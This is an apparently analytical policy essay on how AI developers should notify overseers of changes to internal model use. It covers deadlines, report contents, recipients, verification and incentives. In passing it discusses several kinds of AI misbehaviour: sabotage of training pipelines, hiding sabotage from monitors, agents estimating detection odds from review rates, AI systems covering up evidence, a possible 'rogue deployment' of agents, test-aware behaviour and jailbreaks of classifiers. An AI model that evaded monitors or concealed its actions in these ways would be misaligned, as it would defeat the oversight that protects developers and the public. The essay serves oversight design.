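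Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks 14 days is absurdly short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations of models to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add a year to a year and a half. Amodei answers that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on its successor at once, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay. An overseer could read a notice and ask questions in two weeks, but probably couldn't test a model thoroughly.

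### The drawbacks of early notice

A notice filed before a change describes a plan, which may itself change. Anthropic meant to begin pre-training its next model in November 2026, then postponed it to January and said it might wait longer. If it had been required to give 30 days' notice, its October filing would have given a start date at least six weeks too early. The filing might also have been wrong about the method, since Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has been revising its reinforcement learning environments and pre-training data.

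This justifies treating early notices as provisional, but it is a weak reason to do without them. A wrong date does little harm if the company corrects it, and the correction can be informative. An overseer that learned of Anthropic's postponement in October could have asked what the company thought was inadequate about its security. The main danger is that a company changes its plan and forgets to correct the notice. False descriptions survived for years at the NSA in this way. A company that files early should therefore have to confirm or amend the notice on the day the change begins.

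The value of early notice also depends on what the overseer can do with it. ARI would let senior officials immediately halt a developer's activities, including internal deployment. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A notice of intent would rarely contain such evidence, so it would mainly be useful for letting the overseer discuss the change with the developer before other work was built on it.

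### Thin and defensive filings

Companies given only four business days may send very little, or let lawyers remove anything that could cause trouble later. Charnock and colleagues worry about rushed reports. thezvi worries that companies will game risk reports whatever the deadline, and points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its main safety policy. He takes this as proof that the company will make one submission for the law and another "for real" if necessary.

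That example doesn't show that short deadlines cause defensive writing, since Anthropic had months to prepare for SB 53. A longer deadline doesn't guarantee accuracy either. OpenAI spent four weeks investigating the Medicare breach and still sent Services Australia a notice that was wrong about credentials. A company can establish some facts in an afternoon, such as what an agent can now do and since when, and shouldn't need a month to report them. But a good assessment of how the change affects risk may well take weeks.

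### Too many notices for a small office

Short deadlines could also produce more notices than an overseer can read. Suppose an office has four reviewers and each notice takes one of them two working days, so the office can clear ten a week. If five developers each send three notices a week, 15 arrive and the backlog grows by five, reaching 65 after a 13-week quarter. If the office reads notices in order, a new one then waits six and a half weeks, or 45.5 days, before anyone looks at it. That equals the average wait under quarterly reporting, and the wait will keep growing while notices arrive at this rate.

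The numbers are invented, but Europe's bank supervisors have been overloaded, which suggests that the problem is real. An AI office might have an even harder time, because it would compete for engineers with the companies it oversees.

More staff and shorter reports would both help. ARI wants dedicated funding and special hiring authority for the government's examiners. Charnock and colleagues support a suggestion by Delaney and colleagues that a report's depth should depend on how much capability or risk has increased since the last one. Charnock and colleagues also expect companies to bear most of the cost at the start, when they inventory their internal models, and much less for each later report.

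### Lost time and protected incumbents

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, objected in August 2026 to proposals for testing and approving models before release. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic, he called the idea a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He predicted that models would wait in line for tests, that China would win the race, and that the result would be "pure regulatory capture".

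His complaint about queues is persuasive against a rule that makes a company wait until an understaffed office replies. It doesn't apply to notice at first use or afterwards, because the company is already working while the overseer reads. It also has less force against a waiting period that expires automatically. An overseer with a backlog then loses its chance to object, but the company still waits only the fixed number of days.

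Those days would still slow developers down. In the essay that Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* covers, Amodei acknowledged "costly delays" from holding models back. He called Anthropic's six-week postponement "very substantial". His reason, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), is that the top American laboratories usually stay within a few months of each other and seldom lead their Chinese rivals by more than six to 12 months. A 90-day wait is a quarter to a half of that lead over China, and it would recur with every model that qualified. The actual loss would be smaller, since researchers could keep using older models in the meantime and could use the new one for other work. But if AI comes to do most of the research, a ban on using the best model for it will slow developers more, at about the time when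 the ban matters most.

Other critics think the rules would protect established companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that rules designed for laboratories with many lawyers let established companies write them and then keep newcomers out. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) points out that large firms can absorb compliance costs more easily than new competitors.

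The proposals partly address this by exempting small companies. ARI would apply the rules only to developers that cross its computing threshold and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, and Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems. A challenger would still face the full burden on crossing the threshold, just as it began to compete seriously. A waiting period might favour that challenger, because Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the frontier. A company that was catching up would not have to wait while the leader did. The incumbency objection is weaker against a requirement only to give notice, which burdens developers much less than waiting.

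Representative Greg Casar considers a slowdown insufficient and wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If he is right, no reporting deadline would be enough, but officials would still need prompt notice to enforce a ban.

### A brief notice followed by a full one

Splitting the notice in two would ease several of these problems. The company would send a few lines within four business days of discovering an unplanned change, or before first using a planned one, and a full account perhaps 30 days later. Stock exchanges already report serious incidents to the SEC in two steps, and OpenAI's new promise to notify people before it fully understands a case is consistent with sending a brief notice first.

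The imaginary office with four reviewers could handle this arrangement. If each short notice took half an hour to read, 15 of them would take 7.5 hours a week, or about one person's working day. If three looked serious enough for a two-day review of the full account, the office would need about seven of its 20 days of reviewer time each week, instead of the 30 needed to review all 15 in full.

The choice of those three is the weak point, because a reviewer with half an hour has to trust the company's description. Boeing's staff, for example, made MCAS sound like an addition to an old function when it was new. The office could use spare time to review a few of the other 12 in full, chosen at random. It should also require the full account by a fixed date, even if the company is still investigating. Otherwise, the company could postpone the second notice indefinitely by saying "we are validating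 the facts".

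## What a notice should say, and who should receive it

If a company sends a few lines first and a full account later, the first document only has to state what changed, when, and whom the overseer should call. The full account is harder to specify. Two groups of researchers have drafted lists of what companies should report about internal models, though both wrote them more for regular reports than for notices of a single change.

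### Four kinds of information

Charnock and colleagues sort the information into four categories. They expect companies to give the public a high-level version and send the details privately to regulators or trusted evaluators.

| Category | What the company would report | What an overseer could learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, scores on tests of AI research, the share of in-house use that goes to these models | How fast the company is progressing and how risky its models may be | Rivals learn its research strategy |
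| Usage | Tasks, how long models work without human steering, the share of changes to the training pipeline that an expert reviews | How far an accident could spread | Rivals copy new uses, or the company gets bad publicity |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, how hard the company has tried to defeat it, scores on tests for misalignment | Whether the safeguards suit the risk | Attackers learn where the weak points are |
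| Governance | Prohibited uses, who has access, which behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond | Whether the company is prepared for trouble | The company avoids examining itself too closely |

They accept that answering everything would be a burden, so they choose four disclosures for companies to make first:

1. **Which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it would respond to them.** Companies that have signed the EU Code must already report serious incidents throughout a model's life, so telling a state office as well would cost little.
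2. **Broadly, how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models.** Anthropic and OpenAI may already need this information, because their own safety policies cover internal models that go well beyond earlier ones.
3. **What safety mitigations are in place.** OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents, and Anthropic has promised central logs that bring concerning behaviour to light.
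4. **What proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how.** An error or act of sabotage that nobody catches could pass into later models, and the figure is cheap to provide.

The main argument for the first three disclosures is that companies already do something similar. This makes them easy to ask for, but it is weak evidence that they are the most useful ones. The fourth has a better argument, and it is the only one that directly covers case B, in which agents merge changes into the training pipeline without human review.

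Even that percentage could be falsely reassuring. If experts review 95% of the 1,000 changes a company makes each week, the 50 they don't review could all be in the code that calculates rewards. An overseer would need separate figures for each part of the pipeline.

Case A, in which the reward process can read the chain of thought, might not appear in any of the four. The nearest item on the full list is the model's score on tests of whether people can monitor its reasoning, and that score might barely change. It would be simpler to ask about the reward process itself, as Kolt and colleagues suggested in 2024.

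Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how long each internal deployment had been running, but gave this a lower priority. That is reasonable for a quarterly report, but a notice needs a start date because otherwise the overseer can't tell whether the company met its deadline. Dates are also useful later, as when Delaney and colleagues worked out that Mythos Preview was in internal use for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it, because Anthropic's system card dated the first internal version to 24 February 2026.

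### The internal-use risk report

Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide so that one report could satisfy California, New York and the EU Code. They start from three harmful outcomes: sabotage of the company's AI research, catastrophic misuse such as developing a bioweapon, and theft of model weights. Either a model acting on its own or a malicious employee could cause any of these, so the company makes one argument about the model and another about employees, each covering means, motive and opportunity.

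| Source of the threat | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model acting on its own | Results on research and coding tests, how much of its reasoning people can read | Behaviour when it seems to be unobserved, attempts to game rewards | Permissions, monitoring, results of deliberate attempts to defeat the controls |
| An employee or contractor | How much more the model helps with weapons or cyberattacks than public models do | Vetting, past security violations | Who has access to what, logging, defences against coercion |

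They expect arguments about means to weaken first, because models keep getting more capable. They think motive will matter most in the long run, although it is hard to measure in a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test.

A company has to argue that using its model internally adds no meaningful risk beyond what public AI systems and other tools already pose, rather than show that the model is free of risk. This standard is practical, but it becomes more lenient whenever someone releases a more dangerous public model.

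The guide's best feature is its rules on how to write the report. A company must present the strongest counterarguments to its conclusion, state its uncertainty, and describe its test methods in a technical annex. If it leaves out a type of evidence the guide lists, it must explain why, because otherwise an overseer can't tell whether the omission was deliberate.

The length of a notice depends on how much has changed. If a change significantly invalidates the safety case, the company sends a comprehensive update within 14 days. If only part of the argument fails, the company sends a shorter update on that part, also within 14 days. In a routine quarterly report, the company can cite recent tests without rerunning them.

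For case B, a shorter update on permissions, review and monitoring might be enough, unless the whole argument depended on human review. This format also suits case A better than Charnock and colleagues' list does, because the guide includes a question about whether training methods have made the model's reasoning harder to monitor.

However, the guide covers only intentional harm, not ordinary failures such as bad code that a model writes because the task is too hard for it. This is a serious gap for case B, because the agent seems more likely to introduce a bug by accident than to commit sabotage, and no one reviews its work to catch such bugs.

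### A specimen notice for case B

The invented notice below follows the order of the surveillance court's memorandum on a new technique, but has safety questions in place of the legal issues, and safeguards in place of the procedures for protecting Americans' data. A (V) marks each claim that an overseer could verify with access to the company's code, logs and test results, and a (T) marks each claim the overseer would have to take on trust.

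> **Example AI: change in deployment method, 8 March 2027**
>
> **What the method is.** From 15 March, agents running on our internal model M4 will merge changes into the pipeline that trains M5 without human approval (V). Until now, an engineer has approved every change (V).
>
> **How we will use it.** The agents will repair faults and speed up data processing. We expect about 600 changes a week (T). Their permissions exclude the reward and monitoring code (V). We do not plan to extend them (T).
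>
> **What questions it raises.** A mistake or sabotage by M4 could reach M5 before anyone notices. M4 attempted no sabotage in 2,000 test tasks (V), although it may have recognised some of them as tests. We believe it will behave equally well in real work (T). Our safety case relies on human approval (V), so we will send a new safety case by 29 March.
>
> **What safeguards apply.** A second model will check every change before it merges (V). In trials it caught 92 of 100 planted faults (V). Engineers will read a random 5% of merged changes within a day (V). We are confident that these checks will catch any serious problem before M5 enters use (T).

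An overseer could verify most of the facts, but could confirm the promises about review only after 15 March. The claims it must take on trust are mainly predictions, and the company's conclusion that the change is safe depends on them.

An overseer could still test that conclusion using the company's figures. The second model misses 8% of planted faults, and engineers read 5% of the changes that get past it. Even if they spot every fault in the changes they read, 7.6% of faults would get past both checks. If 1% of the 600 weekly changes contained a fault of this kind, about one fault would get through every two weeks. A model trying to hide sabotage might get more faults through.

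The notice also omits the second model's false-alarm rate, which Delaney and colleagues would require. If that model flagged a fifth of harmless changes, engineers would face nearly 120 false alarms a week and might start to dismiss alarms.

The new safety case would also come too late. Example AI's agents would start work on 15 March, and for two weeks the company would have no valid argument that the arrangement was safe. A 14-day allowance makes sense after an accident, but the company could finish the safety case before making a planned change.

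### Six possible recipients

Kolt and colleagues suggest that a government body receiving such information should be able to keep it secure, understand it, act on it, and do so impartially. None of the candidates clearly meets all four criteria.

| Recipient | Competence | Power to act | Risk of leaks or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency-management office, such as California's | Experienced with disasters, but would need AI engineers | Receives reports under SB 53, but cannot halt a model | Depends on security it may have to build |
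| Technical institute, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | High | Mostly advisory | Already handles some unreleased systems |
| National-security agency, such as the NSA | High in cybersecurity, with cleared staff | Potentially strong, under a bill in Congress | Well guarded, but the agency might use the information for other purposes |
| Appointed evaluator, such as METR | High, but with few staff | None of its own | Relies on confidentiality agreements |
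| Court | Needs outside experts | Can uphold or end an order | Low if the judge seals the file |
| The public | Includes many experts, but they see only what the company publishes | Can apply pressure | Rivals and attackers can read everything |

The emergency-management offices in California and Illinois have an advantage because the law already names them as recipients, but their role may shrink. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that grew out of the Great American AI Act draft, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that one of the bill's sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep the more protective state laws.

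Under Lieu's own bill, the Department of Homeland Security would both receive incident reports within 15 days and have the power to order a company to slow down or shut down a system. Defying an emergency order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day. But the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. It probably wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill, and it wouldn't require a notice in case B.

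Technical institutes have the best record of understanding what companies show them. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute access to unreleased versions of their safety classifiers. The government testers found ways to get past the classifiers, including universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on many kinds of request). The companies used the results to strengthen their defences. However, an institute that can only advise needs another agency to act on its advice.

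The NSA would have both expertise and influence under a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would give the agency access to covered models and information about their training before release. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before deploying the model. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

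There are good reasons not to make an intelligence agency the main recipient. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants the government to license frontier developers, advises against putting an AI regulator in the Defense Department or the intelligence community, because the rules protecting "US Persons" would make it hard for the regulator to deal with American companies. An agency that conducts cyber operations might also be tempted to use what it learns about an unreleased model's hacking skills. Even so, intelligence officials are already shaping the policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, also heads the Super Intelligence Force (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

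Outside evaluators can find problems that companies miss. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But ARI doubts that a healthy market for such work exists yet and wants the government to conduct the examinations first. Companies hire the auditors promised under the White House accord, which makes it hard for them to meet Kolt and colleagues' test of independence.

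Kolt and colleagues suggest sending different information to different agencies, so that biosecurity specialists, for example, would receive information about biological risks. This would work less well for cases A and B, which concern training in general and don't belong to any one specialist agency. It could also repeat the failure over the 737 MAX, when the aviation regulator's test staff knew about a change but its certification engineers did not. A regulator with legal powers should probably receive every notice and be required to pass it promptly to a technical institute. Appointed evaluators could then see the notices they need for a particular examination.

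### Courts and emergency orders

None of these researchers proposes a standing court for AI developers, and neither ARI's blueprint nor the bills described above include one. The closest suggestion, from an article in Lawfare, is that each laboratory set up an internal court. The court would interpret ambiguous rules for the company's models and build up precedents, but it would not supervise the company.

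If developers only had to give notice, a standing court would have little to do, because it would have no applications to decide. Courts would become involved only if officials tried to stop something.

An emergency halt under ARI's blueprint would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. If they did, it would stay in force during a quick court review, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. The losing side could appeal.

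Anthropic's draft bill would involve a judge earlier. According to Baker Botts's summary, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

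ARI's version is better suited to an emergency, when even a day's delay could matter. Anthropic's version gives companies more protection against a mistaken order, a reasonable concern after the nineteen-day shutdown of its models in 2026. But under ARI's rules, that shutdown would have ended after three days unless officials had gone to court.

Under either system, the specimen notice could become important evidence. If Example AI's agents turned out to have edited the reward code, a judge could compare that with the company's written statement that the agents' permissions excluded that code. A vague promise of "appropriate oversight" would be much less useful as evidence.

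### Trade secrets, security and racing

Companies reasonably object to revealing how they train their models, because a rival could learn a great deal from a full description of a reward function. A rival would learn little from the specimen notice beyond the fact that Example AI trusts its agents with routine repairs. Kolt and colleagues would share details of development only with government, but would share information about risks and safeguards with independent experts as well, and with other developers that contributed information of their own.

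Kolt and colleagues admit that the two kinds of information overlap, as they do in case A. The design of the reward process is a trade secret, but other developers would benefit from knowing that a bug had exposed the chain of thought to that process. The regulator could warn them about this type of error without describing the rewards.

ARI proposes keeping filings confidential, with security controls that match their sensitivity, and exempting trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests. Companies would have to publish summaries of only the safety, evaluation and oversight information, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public than the rest.

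A legal exemption stops a competitor from obtaining a file by request, but the file can still be stolen, whether from the overseer or from the company itself. The FBI has charged an OpenAI employee with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. If the allegation is true, keeping information inside the company would not have protected it. Each extra copy still adds some risk, which is a good reason to keep notices short and let the overseer inspect the most sensitive material at the company.

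Details of safeguards need particular care. Charnock and colleagues distinguish safeguards such as monitors, whose details could help someone evade them, from alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves and are usually safe to describe. Delaney and colleagues would put evidence about insider threats in a separate confidential annex, for the same reason that companies rarely publish the results of tests in which they hire people to break into their systems.

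They also warn that a misbehaving AI system might read the reports. An agent that knew engineers would read only 5% of its changes could estimate its chances of avoiding detection. Example AI should therefore leave that figure out of any public version and store the full notice where its agents cannot access it.

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would let companies redact trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would materially compromise public safety or a model's security. They would have to identify each redaction and briefly justify it in the public version. Readers would then know that something is missing, but only an overseer with the full text could judge whether the reason is good.

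Disclosure could also encourage companies to race. Charnock and colleagues worry that if one company reveals it has moved a lot of computing power to internal research, its competitors may feel they have to do the same. They recommend publishing normalised or high-level figures, and giving exact figures only to regulators or to evaluators under confidentiality agreements. Overall, they consider the risk minimal because better oversight should outweigh it.

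ARI's plan for a public report combining all the companies' figures would help, but with so few companies, it could reveal more than intended. Suppose five developers devote an average of 30% of their research computing power to autonomous work. A company whose own share is 20% can work out that the other four average 32.5%. If the overall average rises to 42% the next year and the company's own share stays the same, it can work out that its rivals' average has risen to 47.5%. A regulator could publish broad ranges to make this harder.

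Another remedy is to delay publication. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies first tell regulators how an internal model is related to public ones, then publish this after a short wait. The regulator should set the publication date when it receives the notice. If the date depends on the next model release, the company can keep postponing it. OpenAI has already held back some reports of misbehaviour until it had a system card to put them in.

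Companies also worry about lawsuits. Kolt and colleagues note that a duty to disclose test results may discourage thorough testing, and they suggest protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in the reporting scheme. ARI would not penalise a truthful disclosure alone, but it would give companies no immunity under other laws. That seems the better rule for case B. If an unreviewed change later hurt someone, the company's earlier report of the practice would be a poor reason to deny the victim compensation.

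Too much secrecy would also make it impossible to judge the overseer. The surveillance court's 2011 rulings on bundled messages stayed secret for almost two years. An AI regulator could avoid some of this secrecy, without revealing any reward functions, by regularly publishing how many notices it received, how long it took to read them, and how often it asked for more information or ordered a change.

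## How an overseer can check a notice

An overseer could verify eight of the claims in Example AI's fictional notice, but only with access to the company's code, logs and test results. Without it, as Charnock and colleagues concede, the overseer could confirm little beyond what the company chose to disclose. A duty to notify therefore needs a right of access to documents, systems, models or staff.

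Finding a change that a company never reported is much harder than checking a false notice, because the inspector doesn't know that the change exists or where to look.

### What each kind of access can reveal

Suppose Example AI has made two mistakes. It told the overseer that its agents cannot edit the reward code, but they can. A bug has also let its reward process read the chain of thought (case A), and the company has told nobody.

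| Access | False notice about the agents' permissions | Missing notice about the reward process |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | The company may repeat its mistake, but on the record | Helps only if the overseer happens to ask |
| Documents and logs | Permission settings would expose the error | A sample of what the grader received would probably expose it |
| Interviews | An engineer may have seen an agent edit the code | Helps only if someone at the company knows |
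| Model testing | Shows whether the model would misuse the permission, not whether it has it | May show that the model's reasoning has become less informative, but not why |
| Evaluators inside the company | Can compare all of the above | Best chance of noticing something nobody asked about |

Written questions take the least effort, but a company can answer them carefully without revealing much. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage, Anthropic answered questions and also shared existing internal documents, according to Charnock and colleagues. Such documents are good evidence because staff wrote them for their own use, not to reassure an outsider.

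Logs are better still for facts such as permissions, provided that nobody has altered them. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and urged companies to protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure. In case B, where agents merge changes without human review, the company should keep its logs where those agents can't edit them. It could also send the overseer a hash of each day's log, which is a short code computed from the file. If anyone changed the log later, its hash would no longer match the one the overseer holds. The hashes wouldn't reveal what the logs contain.

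Employees sometimes mention things that inspectors didn't think to ask about. The NSA's alert list became known this way, at a briefing. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Model tests and inspections catch different failures. ARI explains that tests can show that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, while an inspection can show that the company never ran its tests. Testing depends on how much of the model the tester can see. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates frontier models, warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control.

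Kodama and Chen explain that under the EU Code of Practice, evaluators should get the access they need to assess the risk. This may include the model's chain of thought, its internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and a version of the model with few safeguards. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days for this work before the model's release, so it guarantees them no time with a model that is never released.

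### What the law lets overseers do

The European Commission has the strongest powers on paper. Its AI Office can request information and access to a model to evaluate it. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading answers or refusing access. The Commission was due to start enforcing these rules in August 2026.

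A company therefore has good reason to answer the AI Office truthfully, but little reason to volunteer information. The Code also requires companies to bring in independent evaluators for a new model, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. A model retrained under case A might well qualify for this exemption, since its test scores could be unchanged.

California relies more on penalties. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for making a false statement about catastrophic risk, breaking its own safety framework, or failing to report an incident or file a required document. Since the rule covers only companies with revenue above $500 million, one fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Illinois will add annual audits in 2028, which could find some of the violations that a state office would miss.

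Employees are California's other source of information. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage risk if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It also requires large developers to give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on what the company has done in response. A broader state law protects any California employee who reports a breach of a statute. In the EU, workers with contracts under EU law have had enforceable protection since August 2026, and they can send reports to the AI Office through an online tool.

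These whistleblower protections may not cover cases A and B. An engineer who tells the state that agents now merge code without review may not be reporting a specific danger or a breach of any law. If companies had a legal duty to give notice of such changes, failing to give it would break the law, and the broader California law would protect an engineer who reported the failure.

The two California laws protect reports to officials, supervisors and certain colleagues, but Kodama and Chen's summary does not mention reports to private evaluators. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes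 this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and evaluators who depend on conversations with staff will learn less if staff are afraid. Lawmakers who appoint private evaluators as overseers should extend the same protection to staff who talk to them.

### What METR found when companies let it in

Companies have also given outsiders access voluntarily, and METR has had the most. In a pilot from 16 February to 16 March 2026, it assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR could use each company's most capable internal models and see some nonpublic information, such as how staff used them (*Progress Report*, 2026). It studied the models' capabilities, their alignment and the companies' monitoring. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set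 of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge.

A company is unlikely to put that conclusion in a notice about itself. METR also looked at four companies in the same month, which helps an overseer judge whether one company's account of its safeguards is unusually favorable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) adds that, apart from exceptions it identifies, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. But a review of one month can't reveal a permission that a company grants the next month, and each company could have declined to take part.

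METR got a much closer look at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, when it saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, also with wide uncertainty.

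The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the investigation found Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. An overseer might not learn this kind of fact if a developer failed to send a notice. METR also considered the most dramatic internal evidence very weak, because it came from informal Slack polls in which staff estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. A company that wanted to impress or alarm a regulator could have put the same figure in a notice without that caveat.

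Access also let an outsider dispute how a company classified its own progress. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of its research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that Anthropic seems to have crossed it already, based on her reading of the policy and her colleagues' report. Bank supervisors can reclassify a change if they disagree with the bank, but METR can only publish its opinion.

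Most readers can't judge that opinion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR admits that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a better reason to keep the details from rivals than from a regulator that can protect them. Such a regulator could read the full report and say whether the evidence supports the report's conclusions.

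### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Amodei pledged in September 2026 to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these evaluators can watch models being trained, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees. An evaluator might therefore discover that a notice is missing, for example by seeing agents merge code before anyone has thought to report it.

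Anthropic went further in carrying out its pledge in October, when it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged communications or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share it if there is a strong enough reason.

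METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the hidden text. *Anthropic accorde à un évaluateur externe de METR un accès* (Soni) describes a lower tier of access for other evaluators, who carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. A regulator that relied on one of those evaluators might never hear about an unwelcome finding.

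OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months testing four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's intentions, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any subversion. The team will see selected training data, training checkpoints and records of interventions in training, so it would have a fair chance of noticing case A.

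METR's first alignment assessment at OpenAI covers only the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but it would probably not notice if the reward process had read the chain of thought in a smaller run.

The rules on talking to staff are a bigger weakness. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently, although Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. Von Arx adds that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

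OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomes the programme but considers it well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. The criticism is persuasive for missing notices, because an engineer who knows about an unreported change may not be on the approved list and may not want OpenAI to know about the conversation. A formal attestation is still useful, since a company that signs a false one can't later claim that someone misunderstood an informal conversation.

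Neither programme substitutes for a legal duty, because the companies chose the evaluators and can let the agreements lapse. Apollo's four months end in spring 2027.

### When silence is cheaper than reporting

Charnock and colleagues believe that developers have only weak incentives to mislead. Whether that is true depends on how likely someone is to catch them and how much they would lose by being honest.

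Suppose Example AI discovers that its agents have been merging code without review for two months, and that nobody told the overseer. A late report would cost the company $2 million in staff time and delayed work during the overseer's investigation. If the company says nothing and the overseer finds out, the company would bear the same $2 million plus a fine. The figures are invented, except the smaller fine, which is California's maximum for one violation.

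| Chance that the overseer finds out | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence, $1 million fine | Expected cost of silence, $20 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2 million | $0.15 million | $1.1 million |
| 10% | $2 million | $0.3 million | $2.2 million |
| 25% | $2 million | $0.75 million | $5.5 million |
| 50% | $2 million | $1.5 million | $11 million |
| 75% | $2 million | $2.25 million | $16.5 million |

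If *C* is the cost of reporting, *F* the fine and *p* the chance of discovery, a company that stays silent pays *p*(*C* + *F*) on average. Reporting is cheaper when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *F*). The overseer would therefore have to catch more than two-thirds of silent companies under the $1 million fine, but only about 9% under the $20 million fine.

This assumes that the company pays no fine if it reports its own lateness. If it pays $20 million either way, reporting costs $22 million, while silence costs $22 million multiplied by the chance of discovery. Silence is then cheaper unless discovery is certain. ARI's proposal not to penalise truthful disclosures can therefore make reporting the cheaper choice. But unconditional protection would let a company stay silent until just before an expected inspection. A better rule would protect only reports made within a fixed time of the company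 learning that it was late, and before the overseer starts asking.

If the duty to report begins only when the company discovers an error, the company can also save money by not looking for errors. Suppose a monthly check of what the reward process receives costs $100,000 and has a 10% chance of finding an error that would cost $2 million to report. Each check then costs the company $300,000 on average, including the expected cost of reporting.

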